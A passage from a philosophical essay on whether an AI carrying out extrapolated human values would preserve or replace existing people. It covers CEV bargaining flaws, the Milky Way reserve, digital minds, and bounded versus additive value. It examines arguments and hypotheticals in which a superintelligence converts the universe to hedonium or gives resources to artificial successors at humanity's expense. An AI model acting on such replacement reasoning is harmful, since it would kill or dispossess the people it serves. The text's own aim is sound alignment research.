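Partial values make agreement harder still. If Bob wants pleasure for Bob and Sally wants it for Sally, full knowledge won't necessarily bring them together. Carlsmith mentions three ways in which reflection might solve the problem, each with a different consequence for existing people:

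- Partial values might disappear. Ruth would then lose her special concern for Tom, as premise 3 predicts.
- They might restrain themselves. Ruth could still favor Tom but accept limits on what she does for him at other people's expense, which is compatible with everyone keeping those they love.
- They might *saturate*, meaning that beyond some point, having more would hardly matter. Once Tom was safe and happy, Ruth's impartial values could guide what happened to everything else.

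Carlsmith doesn't say which of these would happen. He calls the claim that people would reliably converge on similar values a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If he is right, we cannot assume that human values would converge, either on keeping existing people or on replacing them.

But keeping existing people requires less agreement than Carlsmith's examples do. Bob and Sally cannot both control every galaxy, but Ruth's son and Sally's son can both live. CEV is also supposed to leave alone whatever people cannot agree on, such as pizza toppings. If extrapolated people agreed on nothing, Yudkowsky would want the machine to shut down safely instead of forcing an answer. CEV would then not protect existing people, but it would not replace them either.

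Carlsmith also suggests viewing the problem as one of power. People with different values live together today partly because nobody can impose their values on everyone else. While that remains true, people can resist being replaced even if others would prefer it. A machine that carries out one collective verdict removes this protection, which makes it much more important how the verdict is reached. Carlsmith warns, though, that AI may upset the balance of power in any case, and that sharing power among several AIs would not help much if none of them cared about people.

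### How a small minority could dictate terms

Bostrom's parliament seemed to protect Tom by letting his mother's delegate trade votes. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Thomas Cederborg, 2023) identifies a serious flaw in the parliament. The delegates negotiate as if a randomly chosen vote would decide the outcome. No vote is ever drawn, but each side's bargaining power depends on what would happen if one were.

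Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else. For each of the others, a good future has a value of 1, nothing at all has a value of 0, and hell has a value of −100. If negotiations fail, they expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Getting nothing is better than this, so everyone else would give the hostile 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as a good future is good, a hostile minority of about one person in 10,000 would be enough. In Cederborg's own example, a few religious fanatics want to punish everyone else as heretics. The fanatics can make the heretics agree to a terrible punishment as long as the machine can find a much worse one.

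Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on the Arbital page that the criticism was more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Yudkowsky's note also covers minorities who aren't cruel but want something that happens to be terrible for others. Suppose that 1% of delegates would replace everyone for the newcomers' sake. If the other delegates think this is no worse than getting nothing, they lose only about 1% of their expected value and have little reason to make concessions. But if losing the people they love is as bad for them as hell was in the calculation, the 1% could demand nearly all resources for the newcomers in exchange for sparing existing people. Under this bargaining rule, the strong attachments that protected Tom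 when the machine compared the strength of preferences make the people who love him easier to pressure.

Cederborg proposes a different rule. The machine would count a preference about a person only if it was a form of concern for that person's well-being or if that person approved of its being counted. Ruth's wish for Tom to have a long and happy life would count, while a stranger's wish to replace the recluse would not, unless the recluse agreed. This is close to giving everyone a veto over their own replacement. But it is hard to decide whom a preference is about. Someone might want the newcomers to have every habitable planet without having any preference about the recluse, yet fulfilling that wish would leave the recluse with nowhere to live.

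Other ways of combining preferences have their own problems. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, discusses several:

- If the machine chooses whatever would win every one-on-one vote, a united 51% can do anything to the other 49%, even if the majority barely cares. Removing the random dictator from Bostrom's parliament leads back to this problem.
- The machine could rescale everyone's preferences to have the same variance across possible outcomes and then add them up. This favors anyone who wants exactly one outcome and finds all others equally bad. With *N* outcomes, the rescaled gap between that person's best and worst outcomes is about √*N*, while someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the rest has a gap of 2. One such person could outvote 8 billion others if there were more than about 2.6 × 10^20 outcomes, and there are far more possible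 designs for a successor AI than that.
- The machine could consider only changes that make nobody worse off. This would rule out replacing anyone who wants to live, but in a group of billions, every possible action, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off.

Cederborg concludes that the problem lies in building any AI that does what a group wants, because each individual then has almost no influence over the AI's goals for them. Yudkowsky had considered starting from individual wishes instead, but he objected that humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in how the individual wishes interacted would be permanent. An infant's wishes, extrapolated on their own, might not include growing up to be human. Cederborg's rule about Steve seems to need less than a fully individual procedure, but it is still the kind of built-in right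 that Yudkowsky refused to write.

### A selfish majority

Arbital returns to Yudkowsky's worry about "bastards" with a larger majority. Suppose that 90% of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would be happy to create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy being god-emperors so much that even a strongly opposed minority could not outweigh them. The proposed remedy is a series of checks:

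1. The machine extrapolates everyone's values and works out the collective verdict.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They can accept or reject the verdict but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
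4. The contributors vote on the new verdict. If they reject that too, the machine shuts down.

The machine also removes strategic thinking from the contributors' votes, so they judge only whether an outcome is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get a better one by refusing. Arbital presents the third step as poetic justice, because people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others have little reason to complain when the programmers exclude that part of them.

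These checks would help if a selfish majority wanted to get rid of everyone else. A majority that favored replacement out of concern for the newcomers would be harder to stop, because the third step removes indifference to others, which wouldn't be their motive. Only the contributors could then reject the verdict. Sutton's remark about AIs killing everyone suggests that contributors to an AI project may be unusually sympathetic to artificial successors, and the people who would die have no separate vote.

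## What it would cost to keep existing people

Premise 4 of the replacement argument is that, attachment aside, replacing existing people is better by people's own values than keeping them. If that is right, keeping them means giving up the value that newcomers would have realized with the same resources. Someone whose attachment survives reflection still has to decide whether to accept that loss.

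### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller begins by assuming that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, emotion and creativity, and that we could leave out our defects. Evolution shaped humans to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Artificial beings could be wise, caring and permanently healthy.

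His moral premise, the *Future Beneficence Principle*, is that we should make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make future lives much better, even if this changes who will be born. He argues for it from a principle he expects more people to accept, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain of our own. For example, heating the climate for profit would be wrong even though the people who suffered most would not have existed otherwise.

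Shiller sees no good way to accept the principle about harm and reject the one about benefit. He finds it suspect to claim that harming people is worse than merely allowing them to be less happy. Nor can we appeal to the idea that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it, because when our choice determines who will exist, nobody's well-being goes up or down. We can only choose between a happier population and a less happy one. Most large policies also have both good and bad effects on the far future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

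Shiller argues that the land, energy and effort that support humans could support artificial beings with better lives, so our children should eventually be artificial. He leaves open how strong this "should" is. He calls stepping aside the good and decent thing to do, but doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong or that anyone should stop people from having children.

Shiller also considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make human lives valuable. He replies that designers could give the newcomers whatever limitations were best for them, including mortality or bad luck in love, and that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right ones. To the objection that humans make the world more diverse, he replies that artificial minds could vary much more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. Those communities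 would preserve the species but would not save Tom or any other particular person.

Shiller's principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and gradual replacement seems to meet this condition because everyone lives out a normal life. But he also describes aging as perhaps our greatest physical shortcoming, and death as a tragedy that we have grown numb to. Engineers who could build permanently healthy minds might also be able to extend existing lives. If so, letting Ruth and Tom die after a normal lifespan could deprive them of centuries of life, and the principle might no longer apply. Shiller's argument therefore gives stronger support for not creating more humans than for letting existing ones die.

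People can also object to killing for reasons unrelated to attachment. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill us and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would side with humanity, and attributes this to basic rights to life, liberty and property. Alexander would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not replace us by force.

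Someone could respect these rights without being specially attached to anyone, so the rights belong in *V*, the part of a person's values that covers everything except attachment. If these rights forbid killing no matter how much good it would do, premise 4 is false for sudden replacement. They protect existing people less in the long run, because a right not to be killed doesn't obviously include a right to centuries of life-extending medicine or to a share of distant galaxies that nobody owns yet.

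### The Milky Way reserve

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses an alternative to CEV that he calls *moral rightness*. The machine would work out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and then act on it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Olle Häggström doubts that an objective morality exists, but notes that we could tell the machine to shut itself down if it found none.

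The greater danger is that the right thing to do might be terrible for us. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, an action is right only if no other action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then convert everything within reach into *hedonium*, matter arranged in the best possible way to generate pleasure. Human brains are not the most efficient way to generate pleasure, so we would probably all die.

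Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine sets aside the Milky Way for humans, other animals and whatever they might grow into, and converts the other hundred billion galaxies. He is inclined to prefer this, and thinks the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight, since the machine would still achieve nearly all the possible good.

Häggström objects that the decision affects only the Milky Way, because the machine would convert the other galaxies either way. The choice might be between 10^24 beings who thrive there for trillions of years and 10^45 beings who are even happier for about as long. By utilitarian standards, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than every other immoral act in human history combined. In his view, defending that choice by pointing to the hundred billion other galaxies may be no better than excusing a murder because seven billion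 other people are still alive.

The comparison with murder seems fair if utilitarianism is true, as Bostrom supposes for the example, but it is less convincing otherwise. A murder victim loses a life, whereas the 10^45 beings would never exist, and Frick's account of procreation implies that we have no reason to create them for their own sake. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and denies only that someone who acts on it is giving morality great weight.

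### Fixed shares and unlimited sums

The dispute is partly about how to add up value. Suppose first that a person's values are *bounded*, so that no future can score more than 1. The survival of existing people contributes a weight *w*. The best use of the universe contributes up to 1 − *w*, in proportion to the share of the universe used that way. Let *s* be the share given up to keep existing people. The future that keeps them, *K*, and the future that replaces them, *R*, then have these values:

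*U*(*K*) = *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)

*U*(*R*) = 1 − *w*

Keeping existing people is better when

*w* / (1 − *w*) > *s*

With a hundred billion galaxies, *s* is about 10^−11 for the Milky Way. Someone who gave existing people only a millionth of the total weight would still want to keep them, because that weight is 100,000 times *s*. Forethought, a research organization, estimates that civilization could affect 20 billion galaxies. That would make *s* five times as large, but the weight would still be 20,000 times *s*.

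Now suppose that value adds up without limit. Each new life counts as 1, and the survival of each existing person counts as *m*. By Häggström's illustrative figures, the reserve costs about 10^45 lives, so keeping today's 8 billion people is better only if

8 × 10^9 · *m* > 10^45

This requires *m* to be about 10^35. Ruth would have to think that saving Tom, or any stranger, was worth a hundred billion trillion trillion new lives.

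Nearly all of the 10^24 beings in Häggström's reserve would be newcomers, and existing people don't need a whole galaxy. If they kept only the solar system, they would use roughly one part in a hundred billion of the Milky Way.

| What existing people keep | Bounded values: weight *w* needed | Additive values: new lives each person must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | More than about 10^−11 | About 10^35 |
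| The solar system | More than about 10^−22 | About 10^24 |

The results differ because existing people have a fixed fraction of the total weight under bounded values, however large the universe is. Under additive values, each person has a fixed weight, so existing people's share shrinks as the number of galaxies grows. Suppose Ruth counts each existing person as a thousand new lives. If each of a hundred billion galaxies could hold 10^45 lives, the 8 billion people now alive would have only about 10^−43 of the total weight, far below the 10^−11 that the reserve requires.

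Whether someone's values are bounded or additive can therefore matter more than how much of their attachment survives reflection. With bounded values, existing people would usually be safe even if reflection weakened the attachment a thousandfold, while with additive values, replacement would still rank higher even if the attachment survived intact. A defender of replacement who was sure that extrapolated values were additive would hardly need premises 1 to 3. If the values are bounded, the defender does need them, because taking back the reserve would be worthwhile only if the attachment's weight were almost exactly zero.

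### Which form extrapolated values might take

Additive values have a consequence that most people would reject. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay on the long-term future, compares a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of leading to a nearly ideal future across the universe and otherwise ends in human extinction. On additive values, a 0.001% chance of 20 billion galaxies is worth as much as 200,000 galaxies for certain, so the gamble is far better. If Ruth would still refuse it after reflection, her values are probably not additive.

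But even with bounded values, keeping existing people can still mean giving up a lot of value. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilizations, humanity's contribution would be a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, value would rise almost linearly with what humanity adds, so the values would be additive in practice. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and it has to be low enough for humanity to come close to reaching it.

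The loss also depends on how someone's values combine good and bad things. One natural method is to apply the limit to goods and bads separately and then add the results. Forethought calculates that, on such a view, a future can lose half of its possible value if as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources goes toward bad things. The Milky Way is one part in 20 billion of those resources, so the reserve would reach that level if about two trillionths of its own resources went toward suffering. People living ordinary human lives would probably exceed that share. The loss in the bounded formula would then be at least a half, and *w* would have to be at least a third.

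There is some evidence that reflection favors additive values. In the population experiments, people told to think carefully leaned more toward greater total happiness. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that advice from superintelligent machines could make additive values more common, and that very rich people tend to turn to whichever of their wants is hardest to satisfy. But someone can want to fill distant galaxies with happy beings and still be attached to people alive today. If that attachment saturates, as Carlsmith suggests partial values might, it could leave nearly all other resources for the wider goal.

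### Sharing resources with digital minds

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) considers how humans might live alongside *super-beneficiaries*, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Digital minds could need few resources to run, think thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps feel pleasures that human brains cannot. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

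*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the chapter conflates two possibilities. A single digital mind might gain more from resources than any human could, or a huge number of ordinary digital minds might outweigh humanity only because of their number. Someone who doubts that many small claims can add up to defeat one person's claim to life could dismiss the second case but would still have to answer the first.

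Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources:

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | How good it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Best from an ordinary human perspective |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best for a total utilitarian |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, and perhaps over 90% as good as A for ordinary humans |

Ordinary humans would lose little under policy C because digital minds could make the world enormously richer. If the resources were 20 billion galaxies, humans would get two million. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore accept a lower chance of both A and B in exchange for a higher chance of C.

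Häggström's objection applies here too, since 0.01% of such a future is an immense number of lives. Shulman and Bostrom answer it by appealing to moral uncertainty. They think it is most reasonable to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if one believes that super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of everything. They acknowledge that under some methods of handling uncertainty, super-beneficiaries should get everything, but they find this less plausible.

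Even if reflection removed all special concern for existing people, an idealized person who was nearly certain that the attachment was arbitrary might still keep a small reserve for them in case this was a mistake. The reserve would be much harder to defend if idealization left no moral uncertainty.

Making such an agreement last is harder. Before anyone creates super-beneficiaries, we can deny that possible beings have a claim on us, but that argument fails once they exist. A simple utilitarian would then give them everything and let humanity perish as soon as humans stopped being useful. More familiar principles, such as paying everyone an equal basic income, could also endanger humans. If digital minds copied themselves quickly, each person's share could fall below what a human needs to survive.

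Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Some people would object to engineering anyone's preferences, as many object to parents choosing their children's character. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good consequences.

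### Near and far galaxies

Another way to share is by location. In an online discussion of successionism, one participant proposed giving everything within a billion light-years to people with ordinary hopes for their friends and families, and everything farther away to impartial people who want as much value as possible. If civilization can reach about 10 billion light-years, and galaxies are spread evenly through space, the near region holds about a thousandth of the reachable galaxies, which is ten times the human share under policy C. Another participant wondered whether people with ordinary values care about anything beyond the solar system.

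Forethought describes a similar division as a trade in which people with common-sense values would build their utopia in the Milky Way and total utilitarians would get all the other galaxies. Each side would end up with nearly the best future it could imagine. Even a small minority might secure such a deal, because each side would give up things it cared little about.

Trade could protect existing people even if idealized humans never agreed about them, and Forethought doubts that people would converge on the same values. Reflection might make some people impartial while others stayed loyal to existing people or refused to defer to their idealized selves. For example, you might well buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify putting your partner first. Those who still favored existing people could bargain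 for a reserve.

Trade with the utilitarians works best if the people who want to keep existing humans want something limited. There are only 8 billion existing people, so a modest region of space would be enough. People who also wanted as many human descendants as possible would compete with the utilitarians for every galaxy, and Forethought expects little gain from trade when both groups' wants are unlimited.

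Distance also doesn't help when one side objects to what the other does in its own territory. Someone who wants to end all animal suffering would not be satisfied with a vegan galaxy if factory farms continued in the Milky Way. Threats are also a danger, as in Bostrom's parliament. Forethought warns that using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value on many moral views.

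The timing of the bargain may also matter. Early on, people can get most of what they want from a few basic goods, such as safety for themselves and their families. Once they are extremely rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining wants may be much harder to satisfy. This is a reason to agree on protection for existing people before dividing up the galaxies.

### Improving existing people

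An agent could help Tom become happier, kinder and more talented instead of replacing him with someone who already is. Even Cohen's conservatism about value allows these improvements if Tom remains the same person.

Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch. Our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and many of our traits depend on complex interactions between genes and environment. He adds that even perfected humans would need food, space and other resources that more efficient artificial beings could do without.

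Shulman and Bostrom think advanced technology could make human lives much happier, but that this may take more resources than designing new minds, at least at first. They also warn that radical changes to someone's psychology might destroy their personal identity. Scott Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default. He compares merging to chess, where teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years, until the humans no longer added anything.

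A small change to the bounded formula gives the cost of improvement. Let *r* be the share of the universe that existing people use, and *e* the value an improved person realizes as a fraction of what a newcomer would realize with the same resources. Keeping and improving existing people costs *r*(1 − *e*), so it is better than replacing them when

*w* / (1 − *w*) > *r*(1 − *e*)

If *e* is 1, existing people use resources as well as anyone could, so keeping them loses no value and even the faintest attachment is enough to favor it. This is true even if values are additive. But with additive values, raising *e* only partway to 1 hardly helps. If *e* were 0.9 throughout the Milky Way, the number of new lives that each existing person had to outweigh would fall only from about 10^35 to 10^34.

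Improving existing people therefore removes the conflict completely only if they can become as good at realizing value as the best newcomers while remaining themselves. This seems impossible if the best use of matter is hedonium, because turning Tom into hedonium would be another way of replacing him. It is more plausible if the best lives consist of love, learning, creation and play, as in the original replacement case. Tom already does all of these things, and over a long life he might learn to do them much better and still remember growing up with Ruth.
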